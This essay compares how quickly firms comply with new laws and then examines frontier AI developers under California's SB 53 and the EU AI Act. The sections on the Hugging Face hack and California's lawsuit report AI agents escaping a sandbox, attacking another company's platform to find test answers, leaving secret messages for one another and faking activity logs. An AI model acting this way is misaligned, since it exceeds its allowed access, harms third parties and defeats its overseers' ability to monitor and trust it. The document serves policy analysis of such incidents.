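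Neither number is easy to estimate. Americans argued for two decades about whether the 1962 amendments had left them waiting longer for medicines than people in other countries. The FDA writes that the argument faded after 1992, when companies began paying fees towards the cost of reviews and the agency committed to targets for carrying them out. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists slower access for patients among the problems with Europe's device rules.

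The approver also becomes the obvious target for pressure, as Kelsey did. Fees can add to that pressure by making the agency partly dependent on money from the companies it judges. But a drug company can't choose another agency over the FDA, while a European device maker can choose among notified bodies, which is closer to the old system in Gujarat, where plants hired their own auditors. Unannounced visits are one safeguard. TÜV-Verband, the German certifiers' association, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the Commission's reform would largely abolish them, though its members have a financial interest in keeping them.

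Approval also does little to control what a firm does afterwards unless somebody keeps checking. Giles describes the South Korean ferry Sewol, whose owners had it altered to carry more passengers. The safety authority approved the changes but halved the permitted cargo and required more ballast, the weight that keeps a ship stable. It did not give the new limits to the inspectors, who worked for an industry body funded by shipping companies. They checked only how low the ship sat in the water, so the crew could hide extra cargo by carrying less ballast. In 2014 the Sewol sank with more than twice its permitted cargo, and over 300 people died.

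## Which factor shortened the gap: comparing the cases

Some laws changed what firms did on the day the duty began, while under others most firms still hadn't complied ten years later. The table breaks each delay into stages, measured in years, and marks four factors that might explain it: specificity, enforcement, a procedural mandate, and whether the change was cheap and technically ready. A law counts as enforced if a regulator acted, or a penalty applied automatically, within five years of the application date. The marks are judgements rather than measurements, and dashes stand for missing figures.

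| Law | Enactment to application | Application to first enforcement action | First action to conduct change | Specific | Enforced | Procedure | Cheap and ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The years before a rule binds* | | | | | | | |
| Clawback policies | 13.3 | — | — | yes | — | no | yes |
| 1970 car emission limits | about 5 | — | by the application date, for weaker limits | yes | — | yes | no |
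| *Specific rules and general standards* | | | | | | | |
| Lead limits for children's products | 0.5 to 3 | — | lead recalls fell within 2 years of the first limit | yes | yes | suspended | probably |
| *Whether a law works before anyone is punished* | | | | | | | |
| Insider trading bans (median country) | — | 10 to 12, from enactment | — | varied | no | no | yes |
| *Clinical trial results* | | | | | | | |
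| Posting results | about 1 | about 12.5 | under half on time in 2022 | partly | no | no | yes |
| *Data protection* | | | | | | | |
| Google's button to refuse cookies | 2.1 | 3.6 | 0.3 | partly | yes | no | mostly |
| Meta's consent for advertising | 2.1 | 4.6 | 0.8 | no | yes | no | no |
| *Audits and personal certification* | | | | | | | |
| Audits of larger companies' financial controls | 2.3 | — | failures halved 3 years after the first reports | partly | — | yes | no |
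| *Continuous monitoring and approval before sale* | | | | | | | |
| Acid Rain Program | about 4 | automatic penalty | by the application date | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| New Source Review at coal plants | about 5 | about 17 | decades, one company at a time | no | no | yes | no |
| New drugs after 1962 | 0 | none needed | at once | partly | yes | yes | no |
| Drugs already on sale in 1962 | 0 | — | 98% of the review done after 22 years | partly | no | no | no |

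New York's hiring law isn't in the table because nobody knows which employers it covers.

The table is most useful for showing when each delay occurred. Nearly all of the wait for clawback policies came before companies had any duty to adopt them, so heavier penalties could not have shortened it. The delay in reporting trial results came almost entirely after the duty to report began. The Acid Rain Program and the approval of new drugs did not need a first enforcement case to change what firms did, because a firm that did nothing lost money or sales.

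### Why the table can't identify a cause

These laws are in the table because somebody recorded what happened, usually through a public register, a chimney meter or a court case. A duty that leaves such records is also easier to enforce, so the typical law may have a longer gap than these. But researchers also seek out notorious failures, which would make the gaps in the table longer than is typical.

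The factors also occur together. Four yes-or-no factors can combine in 16 ways, and twelve cases can't cover them all. The Acid Rain Program has all four, so its success can't show which one mattered.

Some of the factors also influence each other. Legislators find it easier to write an exact rule when they know that firms can meet it, so a specific law may work quickly because the change was easy. Regulators tend to sue where compliance is poor, so a simple count of cases could make enforcement seem to lengthen the delay.

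### Cases that differ in fewer ways

The best comparison is between new and old drugs after 1962, because little differed except who gained from delay. It supports the idea that requiring approval before sale makes firms comply quickly. However, patients were already taking the old drugs, which gave the FDA a reason to move more carefully.

Fear of being sued probably doesn't explain why utilities obeyed the acid rain rules while many of them ignored New Source Review. The Justice Department filed seven lawsuits over New Source Review on 3 November 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality and Electricity* (2000). That was 22 years after Congress created the programme and almost five years after the Acid Rain Program began. Utilities were already treating the two programmes differently during those five years, when neither had led to many lawsuits. The programmes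 covered the same coal plants but differed in almost every other way, so the Acid Rain Program's meters, automatic penalty and lower cost could all still explain the difference.

American sewage treatment can be compared before and after 1972. Before then, states were supposed to set standards for each river and use them to calculate how much each polluter could discharge. According to Giles, this led to constant disputes about individual sites, and local politicians resisted upgrades that would raise residents' bills. In October 1972, Congress instead required every municipal sewage plant to add a second stage of treatment. The EPA wrote the standard in ten months. A little over 20 years later, 99% of the 16,024 plants met it, and they discharged 45% less organic pollution while treating 35% more sewage.

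A uniform rule clearly achieved what negotiating river by river had not, but its specificity can't explain all of that success. Congress also let EPA enforce the permits when states did not, and the federal government contributed about $61 billion between 1970 and 1995, or roughly $3.8 million per plant.

About 8,000 American facilities must report their greenhouse gas emissions to EPA each year, and Giles puts compliance at 98%. By contrast, sponsors had reported 64% of the clinical trials due to be reported by September 2019. EPA gives companies an online tool to check whether they must report, contacts facilities that seem to be missing, and automatically rejects incomplete forms. It also publishes the names of facilities that stop reporting without a valid reason. FDA did little of this for trial sponsors.

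The difference is probably smaller than those figures suggest. Giles calculated the 98% by dividing the number of violators by the number of reporting facilities, so a facility that never reported and that EPA never found would not count. Power plants and refineries are also more likely than universities to employ people who handle regulatory paperwork.

The 2005 switch to common accounting standards is the closest comparison for judging the effect of enforcement, because only some countries strengthened their checks on companies at the time. It is evidence that stricter checks shortened the gap, but it doesn't show whether the standards could have worked without them.

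### Inspections, press releases and fines

Studies of hundreds of similar workplaces can isolate a single factor better than any of these pairs. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that safety inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by 9.5% after an inspection and the cost of injuries by 26%, according to the Department of Labor's review of the study. The department rated the evidence as only moderate. The researchers didn't have the list the inspectors had picked from, so they had to choose the comparison group themselves.

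In a later study of 13,251 dangerous workplaces, OSHA had used a true lottery to decide which to inspect. Serious injuries fell by 3% over about four years at the workplaces it picked, according to Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that supported the research. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a result like this about 7% of the time.

The 3% understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces it had picked, and within three years it had also inspected 24% of the others. The lottery therefore raised the share inspected by about 56 percentage points, and dividing 3% by 0.56 gives an effect of a little over 5%. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates the effect at 9% over five years. An effect between 4% and 9% seems reasonable. The true figure could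 be higher if seeing others inspected also made uninspected workplaces safer.

Even a 9% improvement can't do much nationally if only inspected workplaces improve. OSHA and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections in 2016 among 8 million workplaces (Johnson 2017, *Regulation by Shaming*), a rate of about one visit per workplace every 107 years. If inspectors chose workplaces at random and fined every breach they found, the fine would have to be about 107 times what a firm saved each year by breaking the rule to cancel out the gain. Inspectors do better by concentrating on dangerous workplaces, but most of the national effect still has to come from firms they don't visit.

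Publicity can reach those firms. From 2009, OSHA sent a press release to local newspapers and trade publications when the penalties from an inspection passed a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions. A workplace fined $41,000 was much like one fined $39,000, but only the first got a press release. Johnson used this cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres had 73% fewer violations, or about 0.6 each instead of 2.3.

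Violations fell only where unions were strong, so employers may have worried more about their workers' reaction than about OSHA's. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that one press release achieved as much as 210 inspections, while Johnson estimated at least 40 in an earlier working paper. The ratio depends on the method, but even at the lower figure, publicity is much cheaper than inspections for the same effect.

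Fines can also influence firms that don't receive them. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills that had to file monthly reports on their discharges into rivers. Regulators fined them only 24 times in nine years, for an average of $48,000. In the year after a fine, the violation rate across the state fell by about two thirds. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the mill that paid. The effect on these other mills shrank from 64% in the first year to 27% in the second. The 44 formal orders and notices that carried no fine had no detectable effect.

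Regulators may have fined mills after unusually bad spells, when violations would have fallen anyway. But bad spells tended to fade within about three months, and fines came more than five months after the violation on average, so this probably explains little of the drop in violations. Mills might also have reported less honestly after a fine, but Shimshack and Ward found no sign of this when they compared months with and without an inspector present. Reporting problems do occur in other programmes, though. Giles describes drinking water suppliers that skipped tests because a missing report had milder consequences than a bad result.

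Only a little over 2% of the mills broke their limits in an average month, so a two-thirds fall in violations raised compliance from about 98% to 99%. This is good evidence that a fine keeps firms careful under a law that most of them already follow, but it doesn't show that one fine could persuade half of an industry to start complying. Shimshack and Ward also found in *Enforcement and over-compliance* that many mills already within their limits cut pollution further when regulators fined others.

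An experiment in the Indian city of Surat tested rule design. The government made 317 large coal-burning plants install pollution monitors, then put a random half of them into a market for pollution permits and left the rest under the ordinary rules, according to Outlook Business' *Gujarat’s Pollution Market Cuts Emissions by 30%*. Because both groups had monitors, the monitors can't explain any difference between them. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2023) found in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* that plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than the rest.

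Plants in the permit market held enough permits 99% of the time, Greenstone and colleagues report, while only 66% of plants under ordinary rules complied, according to ThePrint. This comparison favors the market, because a plant that emits too much can comply by buying permits, while a plant under a fixed limit has to cut its emissions. The fall in emissions is better evidence, because it shows that changing the rule can change what plants do even when the regulator, the industry and the monitors stay the same.

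### The cost of changing

In the deterrence model, a smaller threat is enough to make a firm carry out a cheaper change. If a cheaper test cut what the pan maker saves each year by not testing from $60,000 to $20,000, a 5% chance of the $400,000 fine would be enough to make it test, instead of 15%. Cutting the cost by two thirds has the same effect on the firm's decision as tripling the chance of a fine. Meta's response to its two orders fits this, since it met the deadline for the cookie button, which was the cheaper change, but missed the deadline for changing its advertising.

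When compliance would put a firm out of business, ordinary penalties may not work. The owners of the South Korean ferry Sewol made almost $3 million from illegal cargo, yet Giles reports that the ferry lost about $750,000 in the year before it sank. It could not have made money within its cargo limit. Regulators who set such a limit should expect firms to break it, and either check every sailing or accept that some ferries will stop running.

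Technical readiness is a separate factor, because a penalty can't make a firm install a device that nobody has invented. A penalty may still encourage research, as the 1970 car standards did. Readiness can also depend on people outside the firm. European medical device makers had to wait for certifiers, however much they were willing to spend.

The cost of a change doesn't always determine how quickly firms make it. Posting trial results costs little compared with running the trial, but many sponsors still didn't do it. Proving that a new drug works is expensive, yet companies did it at once because they couldn't sell the drug otherwise. Cost matters most when a firm can carry on as before while it waits for the regulator to act.

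### When enforcement is decisive

Many economists regard enforcement as the decisive factor. *The Economics of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (Shimshack, 2014) describes environmental laws without monitoring and enforcement as "largely nonbinding guidance". An earlier review, *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011), concluded that enforcement reduces both violations and pollution.

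Giles argues that a well-designed rule needs very little enforcement. Coglianese (2023), in *Step Aside Chester Bowles*, contrasts this view with a saying attributed to Bowles, who headed American price controls in the Second World War. In the usual version, 20% of firms always obey, 5% try to evade the law, and the other 75% obey as long as the 5% get caught. Bowles was writing about individuals, not firms, and put the determined evaders at only 2% or 3%. Coglianese agrees with Giles that there are too few regulators to secure compliance by catching offenders, and compares good design to a speed bump, which slows drivers even when no police are around.

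Giles doesn't reject enforcement, so both views can be right under different conditions. Enforcement seems decisive when firms know the law covers them and can afford to comply, and regulators can see a breach, but firms doubt that anyone will act. The paper mills fit this description. They had numerical limits and monthly reports, and they paid attention to what happened to other mills in their state. A modest fine can then have a large effect, though regulators have to repeat it before firms forget. Enforcement achieves much less when each firm can argue that the law doesn't apply to it, because winning one case does little to settle the next.

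A law's design can replace most enforcement if firms lose money or sales by doing nothing. The regulator must also have enough staff to handle applications and be able to either measure the result reliably or control access to the market. The law must also prevent firms from deciding for themselves that they are exempt, which power companies did under New Source Review.

Physical design can make a rule even easier to enforce. When American cars began to need unleaded petrol, the EPA required them to have a fuel inlet too narrow for the nozzle of a leaded pump. Inspectors then only had to make sure that carmakers and petrol stations used the right sizes, rather than watch millions of drivers fill their tanks.

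## How frontier AI developers have responded to binding rules

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, came under their first binding safety rules in August 2025 in the European Union and in January 2026 in California. With only a handful of firms and less than a year and a half of experience, there is too little data to plot compliance over time. But the two laws have the same kinds of dates as the older laws, and some of the firms' responses are already visible.

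| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Enactment | 29 September 2025 | June 2024 |
| Application date | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025 |
| Enforcement date | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| First formal step by the regulator | investigation of OpenAI, August 2026 (not only under SB 53) | requests for information, 24 August 2026 |

### What SB 53 requires

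California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025, according to *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation. It began to bind developers three months later. Most of its duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year.

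These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report on each new model. Other disclosures go to the state but not to the public. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, and they must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or sooner if somebody's life is in danger. The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

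None of this sets a minimum level of safety. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage these risks. A developer that did very little testing could apparently comply by describing that testing.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. A company at the $500 million threshold takes in that much in about 18 hours. If skipping a promised test brought a release forward by a week and earned the company an extra $5 million, then under the deterrence model the company would skip the test even if a $1 million penalty were certain. The law therefore depends on developers caring about their reputation, or on the attorney general finding many violations at once.

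It is also unclear which companies the law covers, because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they use. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws, cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that only three models were above the computing threshold as of May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Anthropic published a framework even though none of its models were among the three. It may have used more computing power than outsiders thought, or complied without having to. Without a list of covered firms, outsiders cannot calculate a compliance rate, as with New York's hiring law.

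xAI responded very differently to a separate Californian law, which makes developers of generative AI reveal what data they train on. It sued the state in December 2025, days before that law applied, arguing that the law would destroy its trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). SB 53 mostly asks for information that leading developers already published in some form. The training data law asks for information that xAI considers valuable because it is secret, so complying would cost the company much more.

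### New documents, familiar practices

Anthropic published its framework for SB 53 in December 2025, within three months of the law's enactment. The company wrote that much of the framework reflected practices it had followed for years. It has had a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 and is keeping that policy as a separate document.

OpenAI took longer, announcing its own document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May, 147 days after the application date (OpenAI, 2026). The framework also serves as the public summary expected under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU's power to punish breaches began nine weeks after the announcement, so the European deadline may explain the timing better than the Californian one.

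OpenAI wasn't necessarily in breach during those five months, because it had already published a voluntary policy called the Preparedness Framework. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, argued that SB 53 had made OpenAI's commitments binding. In February 2026 the group accused OpenAI of breaking those commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune.

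A law that makes firms keep their published promises gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI now each have one document for legal purposes and another for their own policy. If only the first is binding, a firm can put its more ambitious commitments in the second and drop them later without breaking the law. OpenAI's legal document uses cautious wording, such as that the company "may" seek advice from outside experts and that its risk assessment "may" take place throughout a model's life. But lawyers tend to write this way, so the wording doesn't prove that SB 53 made OpenAI promise less.

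The most visible addition in OpenAI's document comes from the EU's code. It is a category for large-scale manipulation of people, which none of the American state laws covers. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and does not yet estimate the risk before it releases a model. It thinks monitoring after release may work better. OpenAI also commits to reviewing the framework every year, and to considering every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need an update. Some of this may be new work, but outsiders can't easily distinguish it from old routines that OpenAI has now written down.

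CSIS found that, among the laws it compared, bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while stricter ones failed. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down. In July 2025, legislators added a provision on outside evaluators to a later bill, SB 53, but removed it before the final vote. As enacted, SB 53 only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

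Quick compliance with such a law is therefore weak evidence that the law changed anything. A better test is whether developers that used to do less have caught up. CSIS cites a 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. If a similar review in 2027 found that six or seven did, SB 53 might be part of the reason.

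Another reason to write existing practice into law, according to Anthropic, is that companies can then no longer abandon it quietly when competition gets harder. Keeping a practice that a firm would otherwise have dropped would count as a change in conduct, even though the firm did nothing new. The risk of retreat seems real. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports a more recent finding by the institute that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain limits. But SB 53 lets companies revise their frameworks. OpenAI says it will publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days of making them, which makes a retreat easier to notice but doesn't prevent it.

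### A hack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them. It kept the agents in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw and attacked Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to the news site Mission Local. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

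SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to tell anyone. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that the law has four categories of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth has several conditions, and all of them must hold:

- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
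- It did so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
- The way it did so shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The hack arguably met the second condition, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking inside the sandbox, not escapes from it. In July it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena thought the third condition was the hardest to satisfy, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. On 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

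Later evidence makes the deception easier to argue. An investigation published at the end of August by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. The state would still have to show a materially greater catastrophic risk. That test is awkward for a reporting duty, because officials may need the report to find out whether the developer had to send one.

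SB 53 does have one duty that applies to models before release, which is to summarise assessments of risk from internal use. But developers only have to summarise the assessments they choose to make. Arnold and Llerena warn that requiring companies to report on risk assessments, without setting a minimum for those assessments, rewards companies for doing fewer or worse ones.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. This is hard to settle because incident reports are confidential. If a year passes without any public sign of a report, there may have been no incidents, only incidents below the reporting threshold, or incidents that a developer wrongly failed to report. Unlike clinical trials, these incidents have no public register that outsiders can check.

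Most of what the public knows about the hack comes from OpenAI and from investigators it chose to admit. METR and Redwood agreed to look only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine whether the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Their findings still embarrassed OpenAI, so the investigation was not just a formality. But the company decided what the investigators could examine, much as polluting plants in Gujarat once chose their own auditors.

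On 21 August OpenAI became the first large developer to ask for changes to California's SB 53, and it asked the state to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Under OpenAI's proposal, the new duty would apply only to conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The duty would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but perhaps not an agent that escapes without breaking into anything. OpenAI had disclosed an escape of that kind in July, when it paused an unreleased model that had left its sandbox and posted to the software site GitHub.

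### California sues OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November, 118 days after it acknowledged the hack. By contrast, the FDA took more than 13 years to send its first formal notice under the clinical trials law.

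But the suit may not count as enforcement of SB 53. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two much older laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances (harms to the community at large), but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because the unfair competition law allows the state to sue over business practices that break other statutes.

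These older, general laws appeal to the attorney general because using SB 53's reporting duty would require the state to show that the hack met an exact definition, and its own officials had said it did not. The state can instead argue that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and put other people's computer systems at risk. The ban on defeat devices worked in a similar way against Volkswagen. However, OpenAI can dispute what counts as a nuisance, and a court will have to decide.

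Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped. In the complaint, he also accuses the company of failing to follow its own internal policies. That allegation could also matter under SB 53, which requires developers to follow their published frameworks. In the framework it published in May, OpenAI listed sandboxes with restricted outside connections among its security measures. The escape alone doesn't show that OpenAI breached the framework, because a firm can use a sandbox, as it said it would, and still use a weak one.

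The complaint alleges that OpenAI disclosed far less than it knew. According to Bonta, the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In response to subpoenas, it handed over public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described selected incidents in general terms. Even if every message concerned a different incident, many of the 80 would remain unexplained. The total depends on what counts as losing control, since a brief visit to a blocked website and a swarm attack on another company could each count as one incident. No court has yet tested these allegations.

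*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said California's lawsuit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July and to stronger safeguards. Anthropic and Meta had indeed disclosed similar breakouts, but OpenAI's voluntary disclosures were incomplete. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident the company had not made public.

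Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Either could cost the company far more than $1 million, so other developers may learn more about p × F from this case than from the penalties in SB 53.

### The EU's requests for information

The EU AI Act covers more models than California's SB 53. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from cyberattacks. These extra duties normally start at 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to the Epoch AI estimates that CSIS used, about 18 models had passed the EU threshold by May 2026, and three had passed California's.

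The act describes the duties only broadly, so a voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. Companies can sign the code or comply with the act in some other way. Signatories must use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. An attack like the one on Hugging Face fits that description more easily than California's definition, though this would be open to dispute because one of the models involved was unreleased.

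Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the AI Office's supervision as very cooperative in the year before it could punish anyone. The AI Office sent its first requests for information three weeks after its powers began. By then, Mätzler writes, it expected companies to have worked out which duties applied to them, drafted their documents and appointed a representative in the EU. It also asked providers of the most advanced models about their extra duties, and it opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models.

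Three weeks is much shorter than the three years CNIL waited before acting on refusal buttons. In the deterrence model, an early request should raise every provider's estimate of p. But the requests may mainly have produced paperwork, because a provider can answer a question about its risk assessments by describing its existing assessments better.

The EU has been less firm about the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. These rules were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but legislators postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, while leaving the duties on general-purpose models in place. The postponement gives companies one more reason to doubt the new dates.

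### Nineteen days without two models

The fastest response by a developer was to a binding order that no legislature had debated. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly considered requiring developers to submit such models for review before release, but in June it settled for a voluntary scheme. Then, on 12 June, according to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive that barred non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

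Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order restricted only some users, but Anthropic may have had no reliable way to check everyone's citizenship.

This order had nearly everything that shortened the delay in the older cases, and its effect resembles that of requiring approval before sale. The Commerce Department issued it under existing powers, so nobody had to write a new rule first. It named the products, so it was clear whom it covered. Anyone could see whether the models were still available, and breaking export controls can be a crime. Stopping access was also technically easy, though it cost Anthropic sales.

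Acting so quickly had drawbacks. American customers also lost access to the models for 19 days, and an agency that can move this fast can also act on a mistaken judgement. Ordering a firm to withdraw a model doesn't change how it trains or tests the next one. The government also can restrict only the models it knows about, and one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face was built on a model that OpenAI had not announced.

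The order may also make developers less willing to refuse officially voluntary requests, after seeing the government take a competitor's products off the market. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to let a federal testing centre evaluate their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done earlier, although no statute required it. Some of these agreements may instead reflect an interest in the government's expertise.

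### Changes that followed incidents

The largest known change in how a frontier developer trains its models was a response to an incident, not to any of these laws. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

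| What prompted the change | What the developer did | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the EU code | Anthropic and OpenAI published legal frameworks | mostly documents |
| Commerce Department order of 12 June | Anthropic withdrew two models until 1 July | what it sold |
| Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI admitted outside investigators and asked for a stricter law | what it disclosed |
| Research model reaching the internet | OpenAI paused training, then cut off live internet access | how it trained |

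The two laws required developers to do little beyond producing documents, and developers mostly complied. One company did change how it worked, but in response to an incident. A researcher who credited SB 53 with every safety measure since January 2026 would therefore badly overstate the law's effect.

The division is less clear than it looks in the table. By the time OpenAI paused its training, the attorney general had been investigating it for weeks, and its lawyers presumably knew that another escape would look bad in court. The hack might have stayed secret if the agents' target hadn't noticed it. Hugging Face had already announced the breach when OpenAI came forward, so OpenAI's disclosure is weak evidence that developers will report incidents without a legal duty to do so.

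Changes that follow incidents may also fade, as the effect of fines on paper mills did, and a company can reverse a voluntary measure as soon as it becomes inconvenient. SB 53 could make the ban on live internet access harder to reverse if OpenAI writes it into the framework the law requires, because OpenAI would then have to follow the ban or publish its reasons for dropping it.

### New York and Illinois

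Similar laws in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) take effect at the start of 2027, according to the trade publication The Paypers (2026). New York's legislature passed its law in June 2025 and the governor signed it that December, which gives developers about a year to prepare, compared with three months in California.

New York will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. But Arnold and Llerena point out that New York, California and Illinois all define a critical safety incident in the same way. If California was right that the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold, OpenAI would not have had to report it in New York or Illinois either, and the shorter deadline would not help if a similar attack happened again.

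Illinois requires outside audits of large developers, a provision that legislators removed from the bills in California and New York. The first audits are due in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with full access could check whether a developer follows its framework, which neither the public nor, apparently, California's legislators can do now. How much the audits achieve will depend partly on who chooses and pays the auditors.

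## A forecast for binding AI rules

Binding AI rules are too new for anyone to measure their compliance gaps, so a forecast has to rely on evidence from older laws. A forecaster can match each kind of duty to the older law it most resembles, then adjust for what is different about AI developers and their regulators.

### The closest older laws

Developers will probably publish required documents on time even without enforcement. In 2002 about 98% of large American companies supplied sworn statements about their accounts within two months, and European websites rewrote their privacy policies in the month the GDPR began to apply. Frontier developers need even less pressure. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when most such measures were voluntary.

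It is harder to predict what developers will do after they publish a framework. The best guide is probably the American state laws that required plants to plan how to use or release fewer toxic chemicals. Those laws seemed to cut emissions at first but had no visible effect after six years.

A duty to report incidents resembles the duty to post clinical trial results, except that a missing report is harder to notice. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control when investigators asked, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No law clearly required it to publish the rest. American greenhouse gas reporting, where EPA contacts facilities that seem to be missing, is a better model for a specific duty. Europe may already be doing better than California, since OpenAI notified the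 EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Two precedents for outside audits had very different results. Plants in Gujarat filed unreliable audits for more than a decade because they chose and paid the auditors, and the regulator ignored the reports. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the share of larger companies with serious weaknesses in their financial controls halved within three years of the first reports.

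Some laws may require developers to secure their model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. This duty is most like the 1970 car emission limits because, although basic security methods exist, stopping the most capable spies may take technology that no company has yet. But unlike exhaust fumes, weak security is invisible until somebody breaks in.

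Limits on internal testing closely resemble the American drug law of 1962, which made companies send the FDA their early results before they tested a drug on people. If an AI law instead lets each developer judge whether a test is risky enough for the limits to apply, New Source Review is the better comparison. Under that program, power companies rebuilt their plants and described the work as maintenance.

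A duty to delay or withdraw a model can change what companies sell as soon as it takes effect, as drug approval did. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic worked just as quickly. But a vague ban on releasing "unreasonably dangerous" models would leave the developer and the regulator to argue about each release while the model stayed on sale. In the closest case, Meta's dispute over its legal basis for advertising, the company asked users for consent about seven and a half years after the EU adopted the GDPR.

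### What should speed change up

The AI laws cover very few firms. If a law applies to seven developers, only four have to change what they do for at least half to have changed, while Sarbanes-Oxley had to reach thousands of companies. Most of these developers also have safety teams, unlike the universities that had three hours a week of staff time for reporting trial results. Journalists and researchers follow the developers closely, and publicity can change conduct without a fine, as happened with OSHA's press releases.

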